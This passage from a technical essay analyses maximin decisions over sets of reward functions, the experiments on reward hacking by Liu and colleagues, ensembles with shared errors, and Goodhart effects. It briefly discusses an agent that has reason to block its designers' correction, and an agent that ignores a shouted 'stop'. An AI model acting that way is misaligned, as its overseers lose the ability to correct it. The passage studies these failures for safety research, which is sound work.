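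The maximin rule also favors larger versions of A. At a = 1, the original A has a robust value of 6 and B has 7, so the rule chooses B. Doubling the size of A raises its robust value to 12, so the rule then chooses A. Enlarging any option with a positive robust value raises that value, regardless of the utility functions outside the set.

The loss from a false inclusion also grows with scale. If the true weight is 0.5 and the council rejects the larger A because of the weights near −4, it forgoes 12k − 5 points. Neither error is always worse in points. But a council that wrongly rejects A still has the status quo and may be able to adopt A next year, while a council that wrongly builds A may not be able to undo it.

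Which error deserves more caution depends on how likely each is. Suppose the true weight is either 0.5 or −3, and the probability of −3 is q. On average A scores 12 − 14q and B scores 8.5 − 3.5q, so A is better when q is below one third and B is better when q is above one third. C never beats B here. The maximin rule does not use q, so the council can account for q only when it decides where the set ends.

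The council can sometimes reduce the loss from a wide set without removing anything from it. Suppose the weight is either −1 or 1, all four plans are available, and a survey identifies the right weight three times in four, whichever it is. The council can commit in advance to choosing D if the survey indicates −1 and A if it indicates 1. This policy scores 10.5 on average if the weight is −1 and 12 if it is 1, so it guarantees an average of at least 10.5, compared with 9.43 for the lottery.

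The commitment matters because both weights are still in the set after the result is known, so a council that applies the rule again will go back to the lottery.

### Opposed functions and inaction

At worst, a set that is too wide leads the agent to do nothing. Suppose every function gives the status quo a score of 0, and the set contains both a function v and its negative. For any option x, one of these two functions gives a score of −|v(x)|, so no option has a robust value above 0. Doing nothing has a robust value of 0. If an artificial agent takes its own shutdown as the baseline, shutting down is therefore a maximin choice, and it is the only one if v gives every other option a nonzero score.

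An action that leaves v unchanged and improves every other function still has a robust value of 0, so the rule does not prefer it to shutting down. The rule would select the action if it used an interior function to break the tie.

The council avoids this outcome because its functions are not complete opposites. Relative to the status quo, A scores 5 + 4t, so it gains at least 1 point for any t between −1 and 1. If the council ignored income, A would score 4t and B would score t, so the functions at t = −1 and t = 1 would be exact negatives and the council would have to choose C.

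Exact opposites are not necessary, however. Suppose there are two plans and two functions, with these scores relative to the status quo:

| | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| One function | 1 | −2 |
| The other function | −2 | 1 |

Each function ranks one of the plans above the status quo, but the maximin choice is to do nothing, because each plan has a robust value of −2 and a fair coin toss between them has a robust value of −0.5. By the minimax theorem, doing nothing is a maximin choice exactly when some mixture of functions in the set ranks no option above the status quo. In this example, the equal mixture gives both plans −0.5. If the set contains v and −v, their equal mixture gives every option 0.

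A false inclusion can also affect whether an agent accepts correction. Suppose an agent's set contains a mistaken function, and its designers will later notice and replace the agent with one that lacks the function. The replacement would score lower on the mistaken function, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. The baseline can remove this reason if every function assigns 0 to the outcome expected without the agent's interference, because that outcome includes the correction. Blocking the correction would then score below 0 on the other functions, so the agent would not block it. This protection fails if the original set lacks the function that the replacement would serve.

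### A set of rewards that correlate with a proxy

The town example assumes a true weight. In simulations, researchers can also choose the true reward, hide it from the agent during training, and use it afterwards to measure how much true reward the agent loses when the set is badly chosen. Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments of this kind, using a set that contains every reward function whose correlation with a proxy is a given value r.

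They built on Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, who defined reward hacking by comparison with a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing a proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. Correlation is measurable only on state-action pairs, meaning combinations of a situation and an action, that the reference policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a method called occupancy-regularized policy optimization, or ORPO, which maximizes

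P − √(1 − r²) · √χ²,

where P is again the policy's average proxy reward and χ² its departure from the reference policy, for a proxy with mean 0 and variance 1 under that policy. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, this kind of penalty mitigated reward hacking better in four realistic settings.

Liu and colleagues kept the same idea of correlation but looked for the policy with the best worst case over the whole set. Every reward function in the set is the sum of two parts. One is r times the proxy, which is the same for all members. The other is √(1 − r²) times a remainder that has no correlation with the proxy on the pairs the reference policy visits. The worst remainder gives its lowest values to the pairs that the new policy visits more often than the reference policy does. Working out how much this costs leads to the objective from the section on where edges come from,

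r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

ORPO penalizes the policy for its whole departure from the reference policy. The new objective first subtracts P² from that departure, because part of the departure consists of moving toward options with a higher proxy reward, and the remainder does not affect that part. The new objective also gives the proxy less weight when r is low.

The town gives a small example. Let the reference policy pick A, B or C with equal chances, and let the proxy be the function at t = 0.5. At r = 0.5, exactly two reward functions have mean 0, variance 1 and the right correlation:

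| Function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| One member of the set | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| The other member | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 |

Choosing A for certain has a robust value of 0, the same as the reference policy. A lottery with probability 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B scores 0.41 under both functions, and it is the maximin choice.

Overestimating r makes the set too narrow, and underestimating it makes the set too wide. If the council assumes r = 0.9, it chooses A, with a robust value of 0.79. If the correlation is really 0.1, A's true score may be −0.58, because the set left out the functions that give A a low score. If the council assumes 0.5 and the correlation is really 0.9, its lottery scores 0.73, more than the 0.41 it expected, but A would have scored at least 0.79. Liu and colleagues note that a policy's worst-case reward rises with r whenever its average proxy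 reward is positive, so the guarantee for such a policy still holds if r is underestimated.

If the true reward is in the set and every reward in the set has a standard deviation of 1, a policy's true improvement over the reference policy is at least the value of the objective. But the correlation does not constrain rewards on state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, so a policy that spends even a tiny share of its time on them has no guarantee.

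### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested their method, Max-Min, in five simulated environments where earlier researchers had found or built in a flawed proxy. They trained the agents on the proxy alone, with five random seeds per environment.

- Traffic: the proxy rewards vehicle speed, and the true reward counts commute time instead. Both also include acceleration and the distance between vehicles.
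- Pandemic: the proxy covers infections and the strictness and smoothness of restrictions but omits a political feature with a large weight in the true reward.
- Glucose: the proxy is the patient's expected cost, and the true reward is a measure of blood glucose.
- Tomato: an agent waters tomatoes on a grid, and the proxy adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- RLHF: the setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a model with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

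In the table, the reference policy scores 0 everywhere, and the worst case is the lowest average reward over the set.

| Environment | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
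| RLHF | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-Min had the better worst case in all five environments, but ORPO earned more true reward in three. In Pandemic, ORPO raised the proxy reward by 1.75 but ended below the reference policy on true reward, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition, while Max-Min avoided reward hacking. Because it is more cautious, Max-Min gained about a quarter less true reward than ORPO in Traffic and about a third less in RLHF.

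ORPO has one advantage in the comparison of true rewards because its setting was selected using the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that this is infeasible in practice, since nobody can observe the true reward during training. They selected r for Max-Min by its worst-case return instead, which helps it in the worst-case columns.

Every worst-case figure in the table is negative, which matters more than the differences between the columns. All the reward functions in the set give the reference policy an average of 0, so that policy is a complete hedge with a robust value of 0. Neither method found the maximin policy, since the reference policy has a higher robust value than any policy in the table. The Max-Min policy in Traffic is guaranteed only a true reward no more than 268 below the reference policy's. It actually gained 12.70, but the guarantee does not explain that gain.

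The headline figures also exclude the state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited. Liu and colleagues reported the share of time each policy spent on those pairs separately. In Traffic, the share was about 0.04 percent for ORPO and zero for Max-Min, so the exclusion helps ORPO. In Pandemic and Glucose, their method found no such pairs for any policy, though they suggest it may have missed rare events.

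In Tomato, which method looks best depends on the exclusion. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of ORPO that puts more effort into estimating how a policy's visits differ from the reference policy's. Its worst case was −1.09, better than Max-Min's −1.37, but it spent about three times as much time on unvisited pairs. If those pairs all gave the lowest possible reward, Max-Min would do better only if that reward were below about −13,500. If rewards have no lower limit, none of the three policies has a guarantee, because even Max-Min spent about 0.001 percent of its time on unvisited pairs.

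Better estimates can also lower the true reward. In Traffic, the better estimates in the more careful version of ORPO halved the time on unvisited pairs and improved the worst case from −19,600 to −13,500, but the true reward fell from 16.91 to 10.26.

### A narrower set that leaves out the truth

Liu and colleagues also tried a much smaller set. In Linear Max-Min, every reward function is a weighted sum of the proxy's features, with nonnegative weights. They introduced this variant because a very broad set can make a policy overcautious and contain worst-case rewards that make no sense.

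In Traffic and Pandemic this set excludes the true reward, because commute time and the political feature are not in the proxy. Liu and colleagues recalculated the linear worst case using the features of the true reward. It fell from a gain of 0.65 over the reference policy to a loss of 0.17 in Pandemic, and from a gain of 0.20 to a loss of 0.12 in Traffic. Max-Min's figures hardly changed, because it does not rely on the list of features.

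Yet the smaller set led to more true reward. Linear Max-Min earned 16.46 in Traffic and 3.65 in Pandemic, against 12.70 and 1.25 for Max-Min. Although its set wrongly omitted some features, its recalculated worst case in Pandemic was −0.17, still better than Max-Min's −1.11. Such a set can produce a good policy if the policy happens not to damage the missing features. Two environments are too few to show how often this happens, and Linear Max-Min's broader worst case was far lower than Max-Min's in both, at −11,900 in Traffic and −682,000 in Pandemic.

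### How the assumed correlation changes the result

Liu and colleagues had no principled way to choose r. They trained a policy for each of several values and kept the one with the highest worst-case return. The selected r was 0.3 for Traffic, 0.7 for Pandemic, 0.9 for Glucose, and 0.4 for both Tomato and RLHF.

This procedure favors narrow sets. For a policy with a positive average proxy reward, a higher r always gives a higher worst case, so comparing worst cases across values of r means comparing guarantees that rest on different assumptions. A council that picked its lower end for t in the same way would always choose the highest candidate, because that gives every plan its highest robust value, and it would learn nothing about whether the excluded weights were correct.

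The table gives the true reward on its original scale for policies trained at different values of r, and their worst case at the same r.

| Training r | Tomato, true (reference 5.96) | Tomato, worst case | Traffic, true (reference −1,004) | Traffic, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −1.34 | −1,428 | −34,300 |
| 0.3 | 7.68 | −0.96 | −750 | −268 |
| 0.4 | 8.24 | −1.37 | −733 | −314 |
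| 0.5 | 7.38 | −1.21 | −1,034 | −6,168 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | −1.33 | −1,399 | −38,200 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | −5.49 | −1,337 | −9,330 |

In Traffic, the Max-Min policy earned more true reward than the reference policy only at r = 0.3 and 0.4. In Tomato it did so from 0.2 to 0.6, and in Pandemic and Glucose only at 0.7 and above. Across the four environments and nine values of r, it beat the reference policy in 13 of 36 cases. When r was wrong for the environment, keeping the reference policy would usually have been better.

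In Tomato, the reported worst cases do not justify choosing r = 0.4, because r = 0.2 had a better one, at −0.72. But the policy trained at 0.2 spent 0.22 percent of its time on unvisited pairs. The worst case at 0.4 is better only if the lowest possible reward on those pairs is below about −300.

Liu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a trade-off in which a small r makes training overly conservative and a large r makes it rely too much on the proxy. They therefore consider a moderate value a practical starting point when nothing is known about r. The results for large r fit this explanation, but the results for small r fit it less well. A conservative policy should stay close to the reference policy or improve on it, yet the policy trained at r = 0.1 in Tomato earned 0.13, while the reference policy earned 5.96.

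Another comparison suggests that much of the loss comes from training. Liu and colleagues evaluated each Traffic policy at several values of r. At r = 0.9, the policy trained for r = 0.9 had a worst case of −9,330, while the policy trained for r = 0.3 had a worst case of −22. The maximin policy for r = 0.9 has, by definition, the best possible worst case at r = 0.9, so training did not find that policy or anything close to it. In Tomato, the policies trained for 0.9 and 0.4 had worst cases of −5.49 and −0.05 at r = 0.9.

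The experiments therefore mix two causes of failure, the wrong r and an optimizer that did not solve the problem it was given. They clearly show that results depend heavily on r, but are weak evidence about how much of that dependence would remain with a perfect optimizer.

In another test, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlations in Traffic and Pandemic and calculated each policy's average reward. Max-Min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. This is better evidence for the method than the worst-case results, because it doesn't depend on a single adversarial function. But all the sampled functions were weighted sums of known features, so the test didn't cover features the researchers hadn't thought of.

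Anyone who can score a sample of state-action pairs with the true reward can estimate r directly. Liu and colleagues suggest calculating the sample correlation, finding a confidence interval with the standard Fisher z-transformation, and using the lower end for caution. With 50 independent pairs and a sample correlation of 0.6, a 95 percent interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.75. In Traffic, that interval includes both the best setting in the table and one that did much worse than the reference policy. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but only for pairs that the reference policy visits.

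### Reward models that share an error

Most people who train language models define their set with an ensemble, a handful of separately trained reward models, rather than by a correlation. They treat disagreement among the models as a sign of uncertainty. Thomas Coste and colleagues tried this in 2023 with ensembles of three to ten models. According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste's team compared averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The last two rules are more cautious, and both reduced reward hacking.

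Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions later the same year, but found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Models that start from different pretrained versions make more varied mistakes and protect better than models that differ only in the final stage of training. But some failures appeared in every member, and the language model could then exploit all the members at once. The team also found that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

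A shared error is a false exclusion, and the minimum does nothing to remove it. Suppose every reward model overrates an answer x by the same amount h. The lowest score is then

min over j of (u_j(x) + h) = h + min over j of u_j(x),

so the whole error survives. In the town, suppose plan A would raise rents and so deserves 5 points less than any function in the set gives it. At a = 0.5, the council chooses A with a robust value of 8 when the plan guarantees only 3, and B guarantees 7.5. Adding more weights on visitors between −0.5 and 1.5 would not help, because none of those functions counts rents.

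Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much an ensemble's average gains from extra members. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between them, the error of their average score has variance

σ² · (1/J + ((J − 1)/J) · ρ).

At ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 0.6σ² and a hundred reduce it to 0.505σ². Two independent judges would reduce it to 0.5σ², and no number of judges with this correlation can reduce it further than that.

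The remaining error becomes more harmful as the search for high scores widens. Suppose a language model writes K answers and the system keeps the one with the highest average score. Under an assumption that rules out very heavy tails in the errors, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected loss of quality, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most

2·√(2v·log K),

where v is a measure of the variance of the average's error. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises this limit by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The limit is an upper bound, so the actual loss may be smaller.

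*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports the use of ensembles. It bounds the harm from optimizing the wrong reward by the average distance between that reward and the true one, and derives how quickly averaging reward models from different training runs reduces this bound. But if all the runs inherit the same bias from the same data, averaging more of them reduces only the error from differences between runs, and the average still approaches a biased reward.

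*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum to a method that trains the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It trains several models that each leave out part of the data, works out the reward each one implies, and uses the lowest. The paper treats each implied reward as an independent estimate of the true one. This is a sensible way to handle errors due to limited data, but a mistake that people make consistently would be in every part of the data.

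*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems, with rewards based on judgements of its solutions instead of the correct answers. In one version the model judged its own solutions, and in another an ensemble of models judged them. The ensemble made the reward smoother. In both versions accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The model seems to have found strategies that all the evaluators rated highly.

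Liu and colleagues included an ensemble in the style of Eisenstein's in their RLHF experiment. On the original scale, true reward was 15.97 for the reference policy, 16.12 for the ensemble, 16.32 for Max-Min and 16.51 for ORPO. Of the three trained policies, the ensemble had the smallest gain in true reward despite having the highest proxy reward, which is the measure that training optimized. This was a single setting, and the result depends on how varied the ensemble's members were.

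Disagreement between the members reveals only the errors they do not share, so it is a poor warning sign for shared errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone, because adding some amount h(x) to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score the same. The scores fit equally well whether the judges are all right or all wrong by the same amount. In the town, the range of weights on visitors shows how much people disagree about visitors, and it would be the same whether or not plan A raised rents.

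Finding a shared error therefore takes evidence from outside the set, and that evidence can be misleading too. Afrin and Shihab show that when researchers compare the judges with one better judge whose errors are independent of theirs, the better judge's errors look exactly like an error that all the others share, so the ensemble appears worse than it is. They propose using two outside measures with independent errors and calculating the covariance between the judges' apparent errors against each measure, which leaves out the noise in both. They consider this most credible when the two measures work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge, because two similar language models may well make the same mistakes.

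## Is this extremal Goodhart?

An optimizer can exploit an error shared by every function in a value set, just as it can exploit an error in a single proxy. The maximin rule may also have its own Goodhart problem, because one or two functions at the edge of the set can decide the whole choice. This problem most resembles extremal Goodhart.

### The definition and its two mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who decides which states of a system to allow. Each state s has a true value G(s), which she cannot use directly, and a proxy value M(s), which she can. She allows only states with M(s) ≥ c, and she selects harder by raising c. Extremal Goodhart occurs when states with extreme proxy values differ from the ordinary states in which people observed the proxy's relationship to the goal. Selection alone can cause this, even if the regulator does not change how the system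 works.

One mechanism is model insufficiency. The relationship between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but the regulator has learned an approximation that is accurate only where she has data. For example, a straight line may fit a curve well over a short stretch and badly beyond it.

Suppose the true value of x₂ thousand extra visitors to the town is 0.5x₂ − 0.4x₂², because crowding gets worse as numbers grow. In past years the town never had more than 1 thousand extra visitors, and they were worth between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand. The council admits every weight t from −0.5 to 1.5, a much wider range than the past values. But plan A brings 4 thousand extra visitors, who are worth −4.4, or −1.1 per thousand, which is below the lowest weight the council admits. The council chooses A for its robust value of 8, but A is worth only 5.6, while plan B would have been worth 8.1.

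The other mechanism is a change of regime, in which the relationship between the proxy and the goal differs between regions. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant up to some proxy value, and the proxy plus a different constant above it. Their example is wind speed, whose relationship to height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. The town would have a change of regime if its only access road could carry 3 thousand extra visitors but jammed with 4 thousand. Records from quieter years would not show this.

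Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance where a proxy will fail, partly because many more functions fit a finite set of observations than fit the world those observations come from. For example, an image classifier whose training images show insects only in natural scenes may learn to associate insects with foliage, and then fail on an insect in front of an unusual background.

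### How a single proxy leads to a corner

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric account of optimizing one proxy. It represents a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later times counting for less. The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, and its corners correspond to policies that never randomize. A policy's expected reward is linear in its occupancy measure, so some corner always maximizes it. Likewise, under a single utility function, some corner of the set of the town's plans and lotteries is always optimal.

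An agent that improves gradually starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the agent reaches the boundary, it has to turn and move along the boundary, and from then on the true reward may fall.

Suppose the council starts with equal chances of A, C and D, which average 8 in income and 1/3 in visitors. Its proxy is the function at t = 0.5, and the true weight is −1. On the graph of income against visitors, the proxy rises fastest in the direction (1, 0.5). Moving that way takes the council to the side of the triangle between A and D, at about (9.59, 1.13), and raises the true score from 7.67 to 8.46. Moving along that side to A raises the proxy further but lowers the true score to 6.

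Karwowski and colleagues simulated 30,400 cases with varied environments and randomly drawn pairs of rewards, and found a drop of this kind in 19.3 percent of them. The drop comes from the limits on what the agent can do. Both functions are linear everywhere, so it can't come from mistaking a curve for a line.

### The argument by analogy

In that example the agent ends at a corner of the set of options. The maximin rule's inner search ends at a corner of the set of functions. The similarity suggests an argument that robust optimization is a case of extremal Goodhart:

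1. People fit the value set to ordinary cases.
2. The minimum searches the whole set and selects its extreme members.
3. The extreme members have the weakest grounding.
4. The option that the rule chooses inherits their errors.

The claim about ordinary cases is usually right. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series on otherness and control, discusses Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then split. The systems agree about stealing from the poor and giving to charity, but disagree wildly about the best possible world. The *AISC team report* makes the related point that an agent's best actions usually lie away from the region where designers have much data, so the agent has to rely on its prior beliefs about how reliable the proxy is there.

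But disagreement in unfamiliar cases also makes the minimum useful. If the functions agree about ordinary plans and diverge about strange ones, a strange plan usually gets a low score from at least one of them, so the maximin rule avoids it. The fit to ordinary cases does harm when all the functions are wrong about the same strange plan, as in the crowding example.

The minimum selects extremes by Bauer's principle, but "extreme" means something different in extremal Goodhart, where it describes a state in which the proxy takes an unusually high value. An extreme point of a value set can be ordinary. If the council were sure that t lies between 0.49 and 0.51, then 0.49 and 0.51 would still be extreme points.

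The extremes of the set tend to be the least well supported when the set surrounds an estimate, but usually not when it fills the space between views that people hold. Carlsmith mentions classical utilitarians, whose ideal future is full of bliss, and negative utilitarians, whose ideal future is empty. The two groups agree about a great deal, but they would want very different things if they were in charge of everything. If a value set contains both views, the distance between them reflects a real disagreement, even if neither group is mistaken about its own values.

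The last premise fails whenever the chosen option is a complete hedge, because moving the edges then changes nothing. It can also fail without a hedge. Among A, B and C, the council chooses B for any lower end between −2/3 and −3, so it could misplace that end by a point or more and still choose B.

The argument therefore applies only to some value sets. It works best when someone has drawn the set around an estimate, no hedge is available, and the error is large enough to change the choice. Even then, the result may not be extremal Goodhart.

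### Which way the errors push

An optimizer that maximizes a proxy tends to pick options that the proxy overrates. The inner search of the maximin rule instead picks the utility function that gives an option the lowest score, so a badly grounded function matters only when its score is too low.

Suppose the council uses the robust value as its proxy and admits every weight down to −4 when the true weight is 0.5. Its robust values are then too low by 18 points for A, 4.5 for B and 0 for C. Much as in extremal Goodhart, the error is largest for A, the plan with the most visitors. But the outer search moves away from A and settles on C, whose score is exactly right. In a Goodhart effect, optimization breaks the relationship between proxy and goal, whereas here the proxy was wrong about A from the start. The council's loss is the value it gave up by choosing C.

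Wrongly excluding the true utility function causes the opposite error, which can make robust values too high. If the council's lower end is −0.5 and the true weight is −3, the robust values are too high by 10 points for A, 2.5 for B and 0 for C, and the council chooses A. This is ordinary exploitation of a faulty proxy by the outer search, and the edge matters because the true function lies beyond it.

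Karwowski and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they replaced their single proxy with a set. They admit every reward function of a given size whose direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. The policy with the best worst case then maximizes

(part of the occupancy measure along the proxy) − tan θ · (part at right angles to it),

which is again a central score minus a penalty. The binding function lies at the full angle θ, tilted away from the policy.

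They also derive a stopping rule for an agent that improves step by step. The agent should stop when the next step would raise the proxy, per unit of distance, by less than sin θ times the proxy's length. In the town, the proxy has length 1.12 and gains 1.12 per unit of distance inside the triangle, but only 0.64 along the side toward A. The true function, at t = −1, is about 72 degrees from the proxy. With θ = 72 degrees the threshold is 1.06, so the council stops at the side and keeps its true score of 8.46. With θ = 30 degrees the threshold is 0.56, so the council continues to A and ends with 6. The stopping point changes at about 35 degrees, when the set first includes t = −1/7, the weight at which A and D tie.

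In their experiments, this rule prevented every drop in true reward but gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues explain the loss by noting that, just past the stopping point, almost surely only one function in the set would decrease, and most of the others would increase. If θ is too large, the agent stops too early but still avoids the drop. If θ is too small, the agent may in the worst case do as badly as one with no stopping rule.

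### When the set is noisy

Some value sets consist of several estimates of the same function, such as reward models trained on different samples of the same kind of data. For these, regressional Goodhart, which comes from selecting for noise, may be a better diagnosis than extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the most fundamental Goodhart effect and say that no inexact measure can avoid it.

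The minimum also selects for noise, but downward. If ten estimates have independent standard normal errors, the lowest error is about −1.54 on average, and with a hundred estimates it is about −2.51. The binding function is the estimate with the lowest error on the option in question, so it need not have unusual values, and a different estimate may bind for the next option.

This downward selection works against the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law under the name Goodhart's Curse. On this account, an agent that optimizes a proxy hard will in effect seek out places where the proxy exceeds the true value, and the problem grows as the agent searches more options.

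The article gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard error of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the agent's estimates of those have a standard error of $100. The table shows roughly how often an agent would choose one of the bad actions, assuming independent normal errors.

| How the agent scores each action | Chance of choosing a bad action |
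|---|---|
| One estimate | 90 percent |
| Average of ten estimates | 60 percent |
| Lowest of ten estimates | less than 0.1 percent |

The minimum does so well because all ten estimates have to overrate a bad action for it to score highly. But the minimum also penalizes good options whose estimates are noisy. Suppose one option is worth 10 with a standard error of 1, and another is worth 9 with a standard error of 0.1. With ten estimates, their lowest scores average 8.46 and 8.85, so the agent will tend to choose the worse option. With a hundred estimates, the gap widens, to 7.49 and 8.75. The mean of each option's estimates would instead approach 10 and 9 as the number of estimates grew.

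*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that optimizing a proxy does the most harm when very large errors are common. Taking the minimum of independent estimates makes large overestimates much rarer. If two models with independent errors each overrate an option by more than 10 points one time in a hundred, their minimum does so only when both do, which happens one time in ten thousand. If the two models share their errors, the chance stays at one in a hundred.

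Averaging or collecting more of the same kind of data reduces noise, but it does little about a curve that bends outside the observed range. For that, the council would need evidence from plans unlike those it has tried. One way to tell the two problems apart is to rebuild the set from fresh data. If a different function binds each time for no apparent reason, the problem is probably noise. If the same corner keeps binding, more data of the same kind are unlikely to help.

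### Mixtures of nearly right functions

Adding more functions to a set doesn't necessarily protect the council if all of them are slightly wrong. Abram Demski makes this argument about averages in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. The essay withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent averages over hypotheses weighted by their probabilities, beats regressional Goodhart. If a function that is almost right is unsafe to optimize, then a weighted average of such functions is unsafe too, because it is also only almost right. The average may withstand more optimization before it fails, but he sees no reason to expect it to fail less badly.

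His worry applies even when the true function is among those averaged. Unless its weight exceeds one half, it may have no influence, because the agent may find an option that scores terribly on the true function and very well on the others. A comment on the essay describes an agent that gives equal weight to making paperclips and staples. If an object that serves as both is less efficient to make, the agent will produce only paperclips or only staples.

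Demski also pointed out that Bayesian guarantees often assume realizability, meaning that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. He doubted that a true utility function exists, or that an agent could represent it if one did. In a reply, Stuart Armstrong agreed that realizability is necessary. His approach defines the right utility function as the result of a specified procedure, so it is in the set by definition. He added that the one-half threshold applies only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If the function falls steeply when some key ingredient is missing, an agent that averages will avoid losing that ingredient. Demski was reluctant to rely on assumptions about resources.

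The objection about weights does not apply to the maximin rule. Demski imagines hypotheses that give a strange option a very low score but are outweighed by the others. The maximin rule uses no weights, so one low score is enough to rule an option out. If the paperclips and staples were scored on a common scale, an agent that followed the rule would make some of each, or objects that serve as both.

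Realizability carries over in a weaker form. Another commenter suggested that the true function need not be in the set, as long as some member rules out whatever the true function rules out. By the minimax theorem, the robust value is a valid guarantee for every option if and only if some mixture of functions in the set scores every option no higher than the true function does. In the crowding example, the true scores of A, B and C are 5.6, 8.1 and 5. No weight between −0.5 and 1.5 meets the condition, because all of them score A at 8 or more. The weight −1.1 scores the three plans 5.6, 6.9 and 5, so a council that extended its interval to −1.1 would have a valid guarantee, even though every function in its set would still have the wrong shape.

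Part of Demski's first argument also still holds. The maximin option is a best option under a least favorable function, so the agent still chooses an option optimal for a function that may be only almost right.

A set can also start wide enough and become too narrow as the agent learns. Yudkowsky imagines designers who define human values by some property of human brains. While their artificial agent knows little about brains, it is unsure what the definition implies, so it avoids doubtful actions and treats people's warnings as evidence. Then it scans a brain and finds that the definition, taken literally, recommends giving people heroin. It is no longer uncertain, so it learns nothing new when someone shouts "stop". The utility functions that rate giving people heroin as bad have dropped out of its set, because the agent was learning what the definition implied and the definition was wrong.

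If the set stays wide forever, the agent may never act. Yudkowsky worries that programmers might then turn off the caution in cases that look safe. Strong optimization would find the flaws in their definition of a safe case. Programmers frustrated by too many false inclusions may thus introduce a false exclusion.

### Features that no function mentions

The most dangerous omissions are features that every function in the set leaves out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when optimizing a proxy that omits some features makes things worse. Neth starts from a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which every feature requires limited resources and has a lower bound. When an agent maximizes the proxy, every feature that the proxy omits ends at its lower bound, because otherwise the agent could reduce that feature and use the freed resources for one that the proxy includes.

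The same reasoning applies to the maximin rule. If no function in the value set depends on a feature, the agent can reduce that feature and use the freed resources to increase all the others. This raises every function's score, and therefore the robust value. A feature that only one function depends on is safer, because neglecting it would lower that function's score until it became the minimum that the agent is maximizing.

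Omitting a feature does harm only if the feature matters, and Neth compares three conditions for this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own, Compactness, concerns the set of states that are affordable and reach a given level of true utility, ignoring the lower bounds. It requires this set to be closed and bounded for every level. Neth objects that it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and that it guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough. He proposes two alternatives:

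- Minimal Balance: in every state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its lower bound today, and every possible state in which it falls to that bound is worse than today.

The agent falls short of the best state under Minimal Balance, and under Actual Balance it ends up worse off than if it had done nothing.

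In Neth's example, the true utility is happiness plus beauty, x + y. Both are at least 0, and the resources allow any combination with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends with a total of about 4.25, which is worse than a starting point of 3 and 3 but slightly better than one of 2 and 2.

Adding a third good, z, shows the effect a value set can have. Suppose the limit is 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 20 and the status quo is 2.5 of each good, for a total of 7.5.

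| Functions in the value set | Maximin choice of x, y, z | True total |
|---|---|---|
| x | 4.17, 0, 0 | 4.17 |
| x and y | 3.25, 3.25, 0 | 6.50 |
| x, y and z | 2.74, 2.74, 2.74 | 8.21 |

The second function recovers more than half of what the agent lost by optimizing x alone. But the total is still below the status quo, because this example satisfies Actual Balance for z. If z could fall to −5 instead of stopping at 0, the same two functions would leave a total of only 1.64. No weight on x or y at the edge of the set would prevent this, since none of those weights applies to z.

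Neth notes that using several proxies does not fully solve the problem if nobody can measure the missing features. His results describe where optimization ends, not how quickly it gets there, so they give a council no estimate of how far it can safely optimize with an incomplete set.

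## Other decision rules and other shapes of set

Under the maximin rule, a single badly grounded function can decide the choice. Other rules also use probabilities, past behavior or the best available scores, and some still take the minimum but over a different set. Each gives the edges a different role and requires the council to specify something new.

### Minimax regret

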